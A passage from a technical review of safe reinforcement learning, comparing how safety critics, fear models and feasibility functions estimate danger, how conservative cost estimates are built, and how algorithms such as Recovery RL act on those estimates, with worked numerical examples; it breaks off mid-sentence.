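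The estimates assume different policies. Srinivasan and colleagues aim to estimate the failure probability of a policy restricted by the critic. In RESPO, Ganai and colleagues aim to estimate the failure probability of the safest policy. A fear model is trained on a danger buffer filled by every policy the agent has had since training began. Lipton and colleagues define a danger state without reference to the current policy. When outcomes are random, they measure a state's distance from catastrophe by the shortest average time in which any policy could reach it. On the walkway, even a robot that always turned at the edge would take 17.5 steps on average to fall from B. With a radius of 5, B would therefore not count as a danger state, although one in four visits to it ends in a fall within five steps.

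The figures in the table also assume a fear model that outputs true probabilities. Lipton and colleagues train on balanced batches, which raises the output. If every episode starts at A, about 8.9% of the recorded states lie within five steps of a fall, so balancing the batches multiplies the odds of the danger label by 0.911/0.089, or about 10.3. A perfectly trained classifier would then output 0.77 at B instead of 0.245, and 0.45 at A instead of 0.073. A designer who records the original share of danger states can correct the output by dividing its odds by 10.3.

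Sometimes a robot's position isn't enough to define its risk. Li and colleagues study agents that don't know in advance which of several tasks they face, and they estimate safety from the physical state and the agent's current beliefs about the task. A robot at B might be fairly safe if it has good evidence that the floor is dry, and in danger if the floor may be icy. A critic that receives only the position averages over the two cases.

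### When catastrophes can repeat

The hitting time describes only the first catastrophe. Suppose a fall has a cost of 1 and lasts one step, after which someone puts the robot back at A. The cost value function then adds up all future falls. At B it is 0.309 with γ = 0.9 and 1.93 with γ = 0.99, which is too large to be a probability.

With γ = 0.9, the first fall contributes 0.273, exactly the safety critic's value, and later falls contribute 0.036, for a total of 0.309. With γ = 0.99, the first fall contributes 0.705 and later falls contribute 1.22, for a total of 1.93. The lower discount factor is more likely to mislead, because a designer could easily read 0.309 as a 31% chance of falling, whereas 1.93 is too large to be a probability.

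Estimates based on graded costs have no fixed relation to T. For example, suppose a drone crosses a height limit after eight steps on one flight and stays 0.1 above it for ten steps. On a second flight, it crosses the limit after three steps and is 0.3 above it for a single step. The summed, undiscounted violation is 1.0 for the first flight and 0.3 for the second. The worst violation is 0.1 for the first and 0.3 for the second, and a yes/no critic with γ = 0.9 gives values of 0.43 and 0.73. The first flight is therefore more dangerous by total violation, but the second is more dangerous by the other two measures. A conservative estimate is meant to differ from all of these quantities.

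### Charging for danger once or at every step

Two estimates with the same value can affect an agent differently, depending on where the algorithm uses them. A safety critic already estimates a total over the future, so Geibel and Wysotzki subtract risk once when they compare actions. Intrinsic fear subtracts the fear model's output from the reward at every step, and the Q-function then adds up these penalties. With a fear factor of 40, five danger states in a row add up to a penalty of about 200.

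This total is easy to interpret if the fear model is accurate for the current policy and rewards are undiscounted. Each catastrophe has k states shortly before it, so the fear model's outputs over an episode add up, on average, to about k times the probability of a catastrophe. Including the λ for the catastrophe itself, intrinsic fear amounts to a fixed penalty of (k + 1)λ per catastrophe. In *Adventure Seeker*, the penalty is 240 units of reward. In the Atari games, where λ was 0.5 and k was 5, it is only 3 units per life. This may be why the agent in *Seaquest* kept losing lives while its score rose.

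The classifier that Lipton and colleagues actually train would penalize the robot more than this calculation suggests. On the walkway, accurate outputs add up to about 5 per episode, but training on balanced batches inflates the total to about 26. Most of the excess comes from A, where the robot spends most of its time, so the penalty would discourage patrolling in general as well as standing near the edge.

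A theorem of Lipton and colleagues limits how much reward an agent can lose from a fear penalty applied at every step. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best policy spends a fraction ε of its time in danger states, training with an accurate fear model and fear factor λ lowers average reward per step by at most λε. This bound is reassuring when λ is small, but much less so for *Adventure Seeker*, where λ = 40. At that value, spending 1% of the time in danger states allows a loss of 0.4. At 2.5% the bound allows the agent to lose all its reward, so it no longer guarantees anything.

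Simsir and colleagues apply a safety critic in the same way. Their method, RADPO, subtracts a multiple of the critic's value for the next state from the reward at every step, so each violation is counted once in every state that leads up to it. They prove that the total is at least the discounted number of future violations and at most that number divided by 1 − γ_c/γ, where γ_c is the critic's discount and γ is the reward's. With discounts of 0.9 and 0.99, the total can be up to 11 times the discounted number.

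The overcounting matters less in RADPO than in intrinsic fear because RADPO adjusts the multiple to the measured cost of recent episodes, much like a Lagrange multiplier, instead of keeping it fixed. If the summed penalty is too heavy, costs fall below the budget and the penalty shrinks. On ten simulated tasks with a budget of 25, RADPO had far fewer violations than the same agent trained on reward alone and still earned competitive returns, especially in navigation. But that agent is a weak baseline, and the comparison doesn't show how much it helps to use a critic instead of a plain cost.

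### One function for every constraint?

Estimates that give different numbers may still agree on which states are safe. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) reports that a value function learned by reinforcement learning crossed zero in the same place as the standard reachability solution, although their values differed in size.

*The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds a general theory of this kind of agreement. It distinguishes the real constraint, which the world imposes at every future moment (such as not hitting a wall), from the necessarily simpler constraint that a designer gives the learning algorithm. A feasibility function F assigns a number to each state, and the agent can satisfy the real constraint for ever from any state where F is zero or less. The paper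 reviews most existing ways of writing safety constraints and argues that they all use such functions.

One kind of function describes a region that the agent can always choose to stay inside. The best-known example is the control barrier function, which control engineers usually design by hand from a model of the system. The other kind combines all future constraints into one number. Yang and colleagues list three versions of it: the cost value function, with a cost of 1 per violation, the reachability function, and the constraint decay function. The constraint decay function is γ raised to the number of steps until the first violation, so it is zero only if no violation ever occurs.

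In a system without randomness, these three functions identify the same safe states for any given policy. The constraint decay function also has the same equation as the critic of Srinivasan and colleagues, except that it omits the average over possible next states. Yang and colleagues note the similarity but explain that a safety critic is meant to estimate a probability in a random system, while their function is meant to identify a region in a predictable one.

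The theory assumes predictable dynamics, and the walkway shows why that assumption matters. Under the random policy, the cost value and the critic are positive at both A and B, so the feasible region is empty. It would still be empty if the chance of falling from B were one in a million. A designer who wants to use the walkway must therefore allow some danger, but the estimates agree only when the limit is zero. At a limit of 0.26, for example, they disagree about B.

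The same problem applies to budgets. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that most work on constrained MDPs allows a positive total cost, and that the constraint covers every state only if the budget is zero. The theory's safety guarantee therefore doesn't cover a budget of 25, although the algorithm learns the same cost value function whether the budget is 0 or 25.

Which positions count as feasible also depends on the policy. Yang and colleagues consider two ways to use F in training. If the designer applies the constraint to the policy being trained, the robot can satisfy it by learning to step back, so both A and B become feasible. If the designer uses the F of an earlier, clumsy policy, neither position is feasible. To handle this, they train in rounds. The policy minimizes F outside the current feasible region and maximizes reward inside it, and the region grows from one round to the next.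 They cite a proof that the region eventually reaches its largest possible size.

Fear models don't fit the theory, because an output of 0 means only that no catastrophe will follow within k steps. With a radius of 1, for instance, the robot at A gets a 0 because it needs at least two steps to fall. Yang and colleagues put constraints with a fixed horizon in a separate class, since they aren't built from a feasibility function, and use the example of a braking car to show how they can fail.

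### Braking with a short horizon

The car approaches a fixed obstacle and can brake at up to 10 metres per second squared. Ten times a second, its controller plans several steps ahead and carries out the first action. It brakes as gently as possible overall, subject to the constraint that the car must not hit the obstacle within the next n steps.

Suppose n is 5 and the car is 6 metres from the obstacle, travelling at 10 metres per second. In this model it needs 5.5 metres to stop, so it is still safe. But it can coast for five steps without touching the obstacle, so the controller doesn't brake. One step later the car is 5 metres away, and coasting for five steps would bring it just to the obstacle, which the constraint allows. At 4 metres the controller brakes as hard as it can, which just satisfies the constraint over five steps. After one more step, the car is 3 metres away at 9 metres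 per second, and no five-step plan satisfies the constraint. The car hits the obstacle at 5 metres per second.

Yang and colleagues found this pattern across many starting positions and speeds. With a short horizon, the controller accepted states from which a crash was already unavoidable, because the crash lay beyond the horizon. It also braked too late and crashed from states that were safe at the start. As the horizon lengthened, the set of accepted states shrank and the set of states from which the car stayed safe grew. At ten steps, both nearly matched the true feasible set. Ten steps is one second, the time this car takes to stop from 10 metres per second, so a faster car would need a longer horizon.

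A safety critic's discount and threshold together set a horizon much like a fear radius, so the critic can lead to the same errors. The constraint decay function avoids these errors only in theory, because a trained network needs some tolerance above the limit of zero.

The braking car also shows that two constraints can have the same feasible set and still produce different behaviour. Yang and colleagues use the control barrier function B = −d + kv², where d is the distance to the obstacle and v is the speed. With k = 0.05, this equals the reachability function for a car that always brakes fully, so both describe the largest feasible set. The reachability constraint requires only that the next state is still in the set. The barrier constraint also prevents the car from using up more than a tenth of its remaining margin in each step. At 10 metres from the obstacle and 10 metres per second,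 the reachability constraint lets the car coast for another step, while the barrier constraint makes it brake at about 5 metres per second squared.

With k = 0.5 the barrier is far too cautious. At 10 metres per second it requires a distance of 50 metres, ten times that given by the stopping formula. In a second experiment, where unicycles had to steer around a circular obstacle, several started in states that a hand-designed barrier function classified as infeasible and still got past safely. A positive value of such a function means only that the function doesn't show the state to be safe, whereas a positive reachability value for the safest policy, if it is exact, means that a violation is certain.

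Yang and colleagues also trained a neural network to approximate a reachability function for the unicycle, and the function's feasible region was considerably larger than the barrier's. They concede that, because of errors in a learned function, the agent may be unable to stay inside its region. The equivalences in their theory hold for exact functions, but the agent has only the network's approximation.

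## Making the estimate err towards caution

A network's cost estimates tend to be too low where it matters most, because the agent uses them to choose its actions. An algorithm that looks for the action with the lowest estimated cost will find actions whose cost the network has underestimated, as well as actions that are truly low-cost. This bias makes the network's errors more harmful than if they were too high as often as too low.

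Suppose a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or on the right, and both routes have a true future cost of 10. The network's estimate for each route is independently 2 too high or 2 too low, with equal probability, so each estimate is right on average. The robot takes the route with the lower estimate. That estimate is 12 if both are too high, which happens a quarter of the time, and otherwise 8. The chosen route's estimate therefore averages 9, which is below the true cost of 10. With five such routes, the average falls to about 8.1.

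Bootstrapping carries the error back to earlier states, because the low estimate becomes part of the previous state's target. If the choice between routes lowers the estimate by 1 at every step and γ is 0.9, the estimates settle 9 below the true values. An action filter similarly favours underestimates. If an action's true danger is 0.12 and the network's estimate is either 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low, the action passes a threshold of 0.1 only when the estimate is too low.

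Reward estimates have the opposite problem, since an agent that maximises reward favours actions whose reward is overestimated. Overestimates of reward often do less damage, because the agent still chooses the same action if every estimate is 5 too high. A cost estimate may be compared with a budget, so its absolute size matters. Suppose the budget is 25, the true average cost is 27 and the estimate is 24. An algorithm that sets its Lagrange multiplier from the estimate will lower the penalty when it should raise it.

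### Comparing estimates with measured costs

In *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested a version of the SAC algorithm with a Lagrange multiplier. The algorithm is off-policy, meaning that it learns from a replay buffer filled by earlier policies. During training, they ran the current policy for 100 episodes and compared its average discounted cost with the critic's estimate. On both tasks they show, the estimates were far too low and the agent kept poorly to its budget. Wu and colleagues expect the problem to be worse for off-policy methods because old data make the estimates noisier.

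Extra training on the same data, with up to 20 updates for each step of experience, increased the reward that competing off-policy methods earned but did not help them keep to their budgets.

The problem also affects methods that learn only from the current policy's data. Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, examined CPO and PID Lagrangian, whose multiplier also responds to the current excess and how fast the cost is rising. They measured true costs by averaging over 1,000 episodes and found that both methods consistently underestimated cost during training.

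It is less clear why this happens in CPO. The Q-learning target includes the minimum of noisy estimates, but CPO's critic learns the cost of actions the policy took. The policy update still favours actions whose cost looks too low, which may contribute. Another possible cause is that an untrained network's outputs are usually close to zero. Costs can't be negative, so the estimates would approach the true values from below.

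Gao and colleagues consider underestimation a key cause of the constraint violations seen during training. The comparison alone doesn't establish this for CPO, which measures its average cost directly and uses the network only to compare actions. A uniform error would cancel out, so underestimation could cause violations only if it were larger for some actions or states than for others. Correcting the estimates and checking whether violations fall provides better evidence.

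### A loss that raises the policy's own actions

Bharadhwaj and colleagues build the correction into the safety critic's loss. They start from conservative Q-learning, a method that keeps an agent trained on a fixed dataset from overrating actions the dataset doesn't contain. Reversing its sign makes the critic overstate danger instead of understating reward. Training minimises

$$\alpha\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\;a\sim\pi}\big[Q(s,a)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\big[Q(s,a)\big]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

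where D is the replay buffer, y is the usual bootstrapped target and α sets the strength of the correction.

The first term has a minus sign, so minimizing the loss raises the estimated danger of actions the current policy would choose. The second term lowers the estimated danger of the actions in the buffer. The third is the ordinary squared error, which keeps the estimates near their targets. Every state in the loss comes from the buffer, so the correction never acts directly on a state the agent hasn't visited.

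The combined effect is easiest to see in a table, where the algorithm can set each entry separately. The loss is then smallest at

$$Q(s,a) = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{p_D(a\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where p_D is the share of recorded steps in state s that used action a. The estimate goes up for actions the policy chooses more often than the buffer does, and down for actions it chooses less often.

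Suppose the robot arm now lifts the carton gently 60% of the time and quickly 40% of the time, while the buffer contains 20% gentle lifts and 80% quick ones. The targets are 0.05 for the gentle lift and 0.10 for the quick one. With α = 0.05, the estimate for the gentle lift rises to 0.15 and the estimate for the quick lift falls to 0.075. The average estimated danger of the policy's actions rises from 0.07 to 0.12, so the estimate errs towards caution for the policy as a whole. But the quick lift now has the lower estimate, even though it is twice as dangerous as the gentle one.

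The loss therefore raises the estimated risk of new behaviour relative to old behaviour, even if the old behaviour was more dangerous. This is reasonable when the agent has little data on the new behaviour, and the effect fades as the buffer fills with the policy's own actions and the two shares converge.

### Experiments with the conservative critic

Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks. A point robot had to cross a maze with traps in one task, and a car had to do the same in another. In two others, a robot arm had to push a block, without toppling it in one task and without pushing it out of a marked area in the other. In the last, a four-legged robot had to walk without falling, starting from a policy that could already keep it standing. They set the permitted failure probability to 0.03 and ran each method with four random seeds.

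The agent with the conservative critic had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe exploration methods and did about as well or better at the tasks. CPO's failure rate also fell close to zero in the end, but the conservative critic's agent reached that point much earlier, which matters because the aim was to reduce failures during training.

The most informative comparison is with a method that also used a safety critic but replaced the conservative loss with 20 networks, whose disagreement measured uncertainty. It too took longer than the conservative critic to reach a failure rate near zero. This suggests that the loss itself helps, although four seeds is a small sample.

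Values of 0.05, 0.5 and 5 for α gave nearly the same performance, although if the estimates were stored in a table, the last would shift them 100 times as far as the first. This may be because the algorithm limits how far the policy can move in each update. If the policy's actions stay close to the recorded ones, the correction is small whatever α is. The algorithm also caps its estimates at 1, which would limit the effect of a large α. In either case, α is a poor guide to how cautious the trained critic will be.

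The agent still failed quite often early in training when the permitted failure probability was zero. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute this to errors in the critic, which has been trained on few failures at that stage. They prove bounds on the failure probability during training, but the proofs can't fully account for these errors. Across the thresholds they tried, the failure rate fell below the permitted level after about 500 episodes.

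### An upper bound from several networks

Wu and colleagues estimate how uncertain the cost is and add a margin in proportion. They train E cost networks on the same data, each starting from different random weights, and use the mean of their estimates plus k standard deviations:

$$Q_c^{\text{UCB}}(s,a) = \bar{Q}_c(s,a) + k\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{i=1}^{E}\big(Q_c^i(s,a)-\bar{Q}_c(s,a)\big)^2}$$

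An upper confidence bound (UCB) is the mean estimate plus k standard deviations. If four networks estimate a cost of 18, 22, 25 and 27, the mean is 23 and the standard deviation is about 3.4. With k = 0.5 the bound is 24.7, which is within a budget of 25, but with k = 2 it is 29.8, which exceeds the budget.

Networks that start from different weights tend to give similar estimates where they have plenty of data and to diverge where they have little. A safety margin based on the spread between their estimates is therefore larger for unfamiliar actions than for familiar ones, whereas a fixed margin would be the same for both.

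In tests with four to six networks, a larger k generally led to lower costs, but too large a k also reduced reward. With k = 0 (no margin), the agent violated its budget much more often, and on two navigation tasks it never learned to stay within budget. The rest of the algorithm stayed the same, so this is good evidence that the margin prevents violations. For most tasks, k = 0.5 was enough.

The method also adds a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between the estimated cost and the budget. This stops the policy from swinging back and forth across the limit; without the penalty, both cost and reward oscillated severely. The agent then collects most of its data near one good policy, so the networks' estimates for that region move closer together, the margin shrinks, and the agent can gradually use more of its budget.

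The upper bound can fail to exceed the true cost early in training, as happened on a navigation task where costs were rare. Wu and colleagues explain that rare costs make the values harder to learn. Before the networks have been trained on many costs, they may all predict almost none. The standard deviation of their predictions is then close to zero, so even a large k adds almost no margin. The margin is therefore least useful when the agent has little experience of harm, which is also when the conservative loss lets most failures through.

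They also used the method on a real advertising platform, where a policy sets bids for 47,244 advertisers and must give each one a minimum return on its spending. The platform could update the policy only once a week, so a bad estimate would affect a whole week of bids. In the fourth week, the method brought in more than twice as much advertiser spending as the best competing method. Its violation rate was the lowest but still 17.3%, compared with 19.5% to 23.1% for the others.

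### Caution without new data

An agent that learns only from a fixed dataset can't discover its mistakes by trying things, so underestimated costs are more dangerous. *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) combines both kinds of caution for this setting. Its method, DRCORL, trains the cost critic with an extra term that raises the estimates for the policy's own actions. DRCORL has no term that lowers the estimates for recorded actions, unlike the loss of Bharadhwaj and colleagues.

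DRCORL then uses an ensemble's upper bound on cost to decide how to update the policy. If the bound is well below the limit, the policy learns to earn more reward. If it is well above, the policy learns only to reduce cost. In between, the algorithm combines the two updates so that they conflict less. In all three cases, a penalty keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the dataset, which a generative model has learned to imitate.

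Guo and colleagues tested DRCORL on four simulated robots that had to move without exceeding a speed limit. The table gives reward before the slash and cost after it. A reward of 0 matches the worst recorded run, a reward of 1 matches the best, and a cost above 1 exceeds the limit. CPQ is an earlier method that assigns high costs to unfamiliar actions.

| Robot | Imitation alone | CPQ | DRCORL |
|---|---|---|---|
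| Ant | 0.99 / 4.36 | −1.01 / 0.00 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.98 / 19.04 | 0.71 / 14.70 | 0.86 / 0.00 |
| Hopper | 0.76 / 12.14 | 0.57 / 0.00 | 0.68 / 0.79 |
| Walker2D | 0.78 / 5.38 | 0.08 / 0.96 | 0.74 / 0.30 |

DRCORL was the only one of the seven methods tested that stayed within the limit on all four robots. Imitating the data was unsafe on every robot, so staying close to recorded behaviour can't alone explain this result. CPQ shows that a pessimistic critic can fail on both reward and safety. It earned less reward than the worst recorded run on Ant and exceeded the limit almost fifteenfold on HalfCheetah. But DRCORL differs from CPQ in several ways, so comparing them doesn't show how much the upper bound contributed.

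### A memory of unsafe states

The method of Gao and colleagues, called MICE (memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation), raises the cost estimate near places where the agent has recently got into trouble. It stores the states in which the previous round's policy incurred a cost. For each new state s, it finds the ten most similar stored states and computes an intrinsic cost, meaning one that the algorithm generates itself:

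$$c^I(s) = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{\xi}{\ell_i^2+\xi}}$$

Here ℓ_i is the distance to the i-th stored state, measured after a random projection compresses both states to fewer dimensions, and ξ is 0.001. A stored state identical to s adds 1 to the sum, and one at a distance of 0.1 adds about 0.09. The intrinsic cost is about 0.95 if all ten stored states are at a distance of 0.1, and about 0.1 if they are all at a distance of 1. The algorithm also rescales these values to keep training stable.

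The cost critic then learns from the target

$$c + \beta\,c^I + \gamma\,Q_c(s',a')$$

so bootstrapping carries the intrinsic cost back to earlier states along with the real one.

A fixed β would leave the estimates permanently too high. MICE therefore compares the critic's estimate with the discounted costs in recent episodes and adjusts β by

$$\beta \leftarrow \max\Big\{0,\; \gamma^n\Big(\beta - \frac{\eta\, b}{c^I}\Big)\Big\}$$

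where b is the estimate minus the measured cost, η is a step size and n is the number of updates so far. Suppose β = 1, η = 0.1 and c^I = 0.5. If the estimate is 5 too low, the expression in round brackets is 2, so the intrinsic cost gets more weight. If the estimate is 5 too high, the expression is 0 and the intrinsic cost disappears.

The factor γⁿ reduces β as training continues, whatever the error is. With γ = 0.99, the factor is 0.37 after 100 updates and less than 0.01 after 500. Gao and colleagues include it so they can prove that the critic converges to the true cost. The proof relies on the intrinsic cost vanishing, so the protection is also gone if the estimates become too low again later.

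### What MICE achieves

Gao and colleagues added MICE to both CPO and PID Lagrangian, and trained the agents for ten million steps with six random seeds and a budget of 25. When they again compared the estimates with 1,000-episode averages, the estimates were much higher with MICE than without it, and their error approached zero. Violations fell, while reward stayed similar or improved. On four running tasks, the agents stayed within the budget throughout training.

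A further test replaced MICE's intrinsic cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. All three constants reduced the agent's performance, and 5 led to more violations than 3. Adding a constant to every estimate can't change which action has the lowest estimated cost, so it has much the same effect as a smaller budget. MICE raises some estimates more than others, which fits the earlier point that CPO is vulnerable only to uneven errors.

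In the other test, the agent trained two cost networks and used the higher estimate, a standard remedy borrowed from reward learning. This reduced the underestimation but didn't eliminate it. The two networks learn from similar data and targets, so their errors are often the same. MICE came closer to the measured costs and had fewer violations. It also has the advantage of measuring its error during training and correcting for it.

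### Is MICE a fear model inside a CMDP?

Gao and colleagues cite intrinsic fear, and their method, MICE, is similar in structure. Both methods store dangerous states, use them to compute a signal at every step and spread that signal through bootstrapping. Lipton and colleagues subtract the signal from the reward, whereas MICE works in a CMDP and adds it to a cost that must stay within a budget.

But MICE's intrinsic cost differs from the output of a fear model, which learns from safe states as well as unsafe ones. A fear model can therefore learn that a parked car close to a wall is safe while a fast one is not. MICE stores only unsafe states and measures distance to them, so if speed has little influence on that distance, both cars get nearly the same intrinsic cost. MICE also has no fear radius, because it stores the states where the harm occurred and not the steps before them. The safety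 margin that Achiam and colleagues added to CPO is closer to a fear model.

Intrinsic fear never deletes a danger state from its memory, whereas MICE keeps only the unsafe states from the previous round so that its memory matches what the current policy is likely to do. Gao and colleagues suggest that this memory also reduces forgetting. It may do so from one round to the next, but an agent that has incurred no costs for a whole round has no new unsafe states to store. MICE therefore seems better suited to correcting estimates early in training than to preventing the late relapses that intrinsic fear was designed to address.

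### What the caution costs

The most direct drawback of a cautious estimate is lost reward. If the budget is 25 and the estimate is 5 too high, the agent can't use any policy with a true cost between 20 and 25, and those policies may earn the most. Bharadhwaj and colleagues likewise found that agents learned their tasks more slowly under a stricter failure limit.

Caution also makes overestimates harder to correct, because the agent avoids the actions that would disprove them. The same happens with outdated labels in a fear model's danger buffer. An ensemble bound makes this worse because its margin is largest for actions with little data, and the agent would have to try those actions to reduce the margin.

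Bharadhwaj and colleagues note that if α is far too large, no action may pass the safety threshold, and an agent that keeps looking for one would never act. Their agent therefore stops after sampling 100 actions and takes the one with the lowest estimated danger. But the lowest of 100 noisy estimates is likely to be too low, so this rule brings back some of the error that the conservative loss was meant to remove.

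A cautious estimate is also no longer a probability. In the carton example, the critic gave 0.15 and 0.075 for actions with dangers of 0.05 and 0.10. Unlike the inflation from a fear model's balanced batches, this shift has no simple correction, because it depends on how the policy's actions differ from the recorded ones. That difference varies between states and during training.

A conservative safety critic can still underestimate the probability of failure. The loss raises the estimate above the discounted value, but the discounted value can be far below the probability. Bharadhwaj and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.99 and episodes of 500 steps. With that discount factor, a failure that is certain to happen in 200 steps has a discounted value of 0.13. If the conservative loss adds 0.1, the critic's estimate is 0.23, although the true probability is 1.

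A designer who needs both a cautious decision and a realistic probability should train a second critic without the added caution or the discount. Geibel and Wysotzki similarly proposed keeping two risk estimates. The average of an ensemble's networks already provides an estimate without the added caution, but it is still discounted and tends to be too low for the actions the policy prefers.

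## Letting the estimate govern behaviour

Algorithms commonly act on a danger estimate in one of four ways. The first two subtract the estimate from the reward, either with a fixed weight, as in intrinsic fear, or with a weight adjusted by a Lagrange multiplier. The third, an action filter, leaves the reward unchanged and rejects or alters any proposed action whose estimate is above a threshold, as SQRL's mask does. The fourth uses the same kind of threshold to decide when to hand control to a recovery policy.

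### How each use responds to errors

The robot arm with the milk carton shows how differently these methods respond to the same error. A fast grab earns a reward of 10 and spills 5% of the time, a slow grab earns 8 and spills 1%, and staying put earns nothing and never spills. The designer accepts a spill rate of up to 2%. Suppose the fixed penalty is 100 times the estimated spill probability, the multiplier follows the measured spill rate, and the filter and the recovery policy both use a threshold of 2%. The table shows what the arm ends up doing under each method.

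| Estimate | Fixed penalty | Adjusted multiplier | Filter or recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correct | Slow grab | Fast grab 25% of the time, otherwise slow | Slow grab |
| Fast grab rated 1.5% instead of 5% | Fast grab | Fast grab 25% of the time, otherwise slow | Fast grab |
| Slow grab rated 6% instead of 1% | Fast grab | Fast grab 40% of the time, otherwise staying put | Staying put |

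If the critic underestimates the fast grab's risk, both the fixed penalty and the filter fail. The penalty drops from 5 to 1.5, so the fast grab scores 8.5 against 7 for the slow one. The filter allows the fast grab, and since the reward contains no penalty, the arm uses it every time. The multiplier is more robust because it keeps rising while spills exceed 2%. The two grabs score equally when it reaches 400, compared with 50 when the estimates are correct.

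With a fixed penalty, overestimating the danger of the slow grab makes the arm more dangerous, because the slow grab now scores 2 and the fast one still scores 5. The filter rejects both grabs, so the arm is safe but useless. No value of the multiplier makes the slow grab preferable. The multiplier rises to 200, where the fast grab is no better than staying put, and the arm alternates between those two. The arm keeps to the budget but earns 4 on average instead of 8.5.

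A multiplier can therefore correct estimates that are all too low by the same factor, provided it is updated from measured costs instead of the critic's estimates. It can't correct a wrong ranking. A filter only checks whether an estimate is above the threshold. It would block the fast grab whether the critic rated it 3% or 90%, so even a large error does no harm if it leaves the estimate on the correct side of the threshold.

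A recovery policy depends on the estimate both for when it takes over and for what it does next. If the critic underestimates the danger of jerking the arm backwards, the recovery policy will tend to do that. If the critic overestimates the danger of ordinary approaches, the arm may repeatedly move towards the carton and back off without ever picking it up. Unlike a mask such as SQRL's, though, a recovery policy can find a safe action even when the task policy proposes none.

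Filters and recovery policies also respond to new information sooner than penalties do. When the critic raises its estimate for an action, a filter can block that action at the next step, whereas a penalty has no effect until the policy has trained on it.

### Recovery RL

Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that a single policy learns poorly when it has to both explore for reward and avoid violations, because the two aims often conflict. Their method, Recovery RL, gives each aim its own policy. The task policy maximizes reward and nothing else. The recovery policy minimizes the output of a safety critic, which learns from the same Bellman equation as SQRL's. At every step the task policy proposes an action, and the agent executes

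$$a = \begin{cases} a_{\text{task}} & \text{if } Q_{\text{risk}}(s, a_{\text{task}}) \le \varepsilon \\ a_{\text{rec}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The critic rates actions as well as states, so the recovery policy can take over before the agent takes a dangerous action, rather than after the action has led to a dangerous state.

Thananjeyan and colleagues built the recovery policy in two ways. The model-free version is a network trained to output the action with the lowest estimated danger. The model-based version learns to predict how the world responds to actions. It plans the next 5 to 15 actions to minimise the total estimated danger, carries out the first and plans again.

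Before the agent starts its task, the critic and the recovery policy train on recordings that include violations. The recordings don't have to show the task being done well. For the navigation tasks, the researchers placed the agent at random positions and steered it into the nearest obstacle. For a task in which a gripper must pull a red block out from among others, they guided the gripper towards the block and added random noise to its movements, so that it often toppled something. That dataset contained 20,000 steps, of which 363 were violations. The critic and both policies keep learning while the agent performs its task.

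After a handover, the task policy may not learn to avoid the action that triggered it. Suppose the task policy proposes a fast pull on the carton, the critic's estimate is above the threshold, and the recovery policy backs the arm away. An accurate record would contain only the action of backing away and its result, which is that the carton stayed in the fridge. The task policy would learn nothing about fast pulls from this record, so it might keep proposing them, and the recovery policy would take over each time.

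Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore relabel the step, recording the fast pull in the task policy's data as the action that moved the arm back. The arm never executed that pull, but the record correctly describes what happens when the task policy proposes one. The policy can then learn that such proposals make no progress and try something else. The critic and the recovery policy must learn the real effects of actions, so they train on the actions the agent executed. Without relabelling, the agent rarely completed the block task.

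However, the relabelled data can become outdated. As the critic improves, it may start to allow a pull it used to block, while the task policy's buffer still contains records of that pull moving the arm backwards.

### Testing the use of an estimate

Most comparisons of safe learning methods change both the danger estimate and how it is used, so they can't show which one matters. The Recovery RL experiment comes closer to separating them. Four of its six baselines have the same kind of safety critic, pretrained on the same recordings. One is a Lagrangian method, another is SQRL, a third uses a penalty weight that shrinks to zero during training, and the fourth subtracts the critic's estimate from the reward with an adjusted weight. The other two, plain SAC and SAC with a fixed penalty for each violation, have no safety critic.

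The six simulated tasks were two navigation problems with obstacles, a maze, a second maze that the agent observed only through camera images, and the block task with and without another arm moving through the workspace. Thananjeyan and colleagues ran every method with ten random seeds and measured the ratio of successes to violations over all of training. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method.

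They also used a da Vinci surgical robot. Guided by an overhead camera, it had to bring the tip of its instrument within 2 millimetres of a target without touching any obstacles. The ratio was three times that of the next best method, but each method had only three runs. The only competitors were plain SAC and the Lagrangian method, so the physical test doesn't show whether a recovery policy is better than a mask like SQRL's.

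The simulated results are good evidence that how an agent uses an estimate matters, although the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Each critic kept training on its own agent's experience, so the critics were identical only at the start. The researchers also tuned the critic's discount and threshold for Recovery RL and reused those values for the baselines. On the block tasks, only the model-based version clearly beat the baselines, and the model-free version did much worse. Part of the gain there must come from planning with a learned model, which none of the baselines could do.

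Performance on the block task dropped sharply without pretraining on recorded violations, but much less when the critic and recovery policy were pretrained but not updated afterwards. The method still worked well with 1,000 recorded steps instead of 20,000, which would reduce the work where people have to stage the violations by hand.

The baselines were fairly sensitive to the size of their penalties on the block task, while Recovery RL kept violations low over a range of thresholds. This may be because a penalty has to match the scale of the reward, which was a distance in the navigation tasks and −1 per step in the block tasks, whereas a threshold limits a discounted probability and so doesn't depend on that scale. Consistent with this, the best fixed penalty ranged from 20 to 3,000 across the six simulated tasks, while Recovery RL's thresholds stayed between 0.05 and 0.35.

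### When the recovery policy failed

Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when a violation happened. It was in control for 95% to 98% of violations in the ordinary block task, depending on the version, and for 83% to 86% in the maze. In these tasks the critic usually detected the danger, but either it did so too late or the recovery policy took poor actions. The share was lower in the camera maze (58% to 72%) and lower still in the block task with the moving arm (27% to 55%).

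The researchers find this encouraging, because an agent that can't rescue itself could still alert a human supervisor. That would help only if the alert came early enough for the supervisor to act. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was not in control during any of the violations, so the agent would not have alerted anyone to them. The critic was at fault in that task, and a better recovery policy would not have helped.

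### Successes per violation

The ratio that Thananjeyan and colleagues report is

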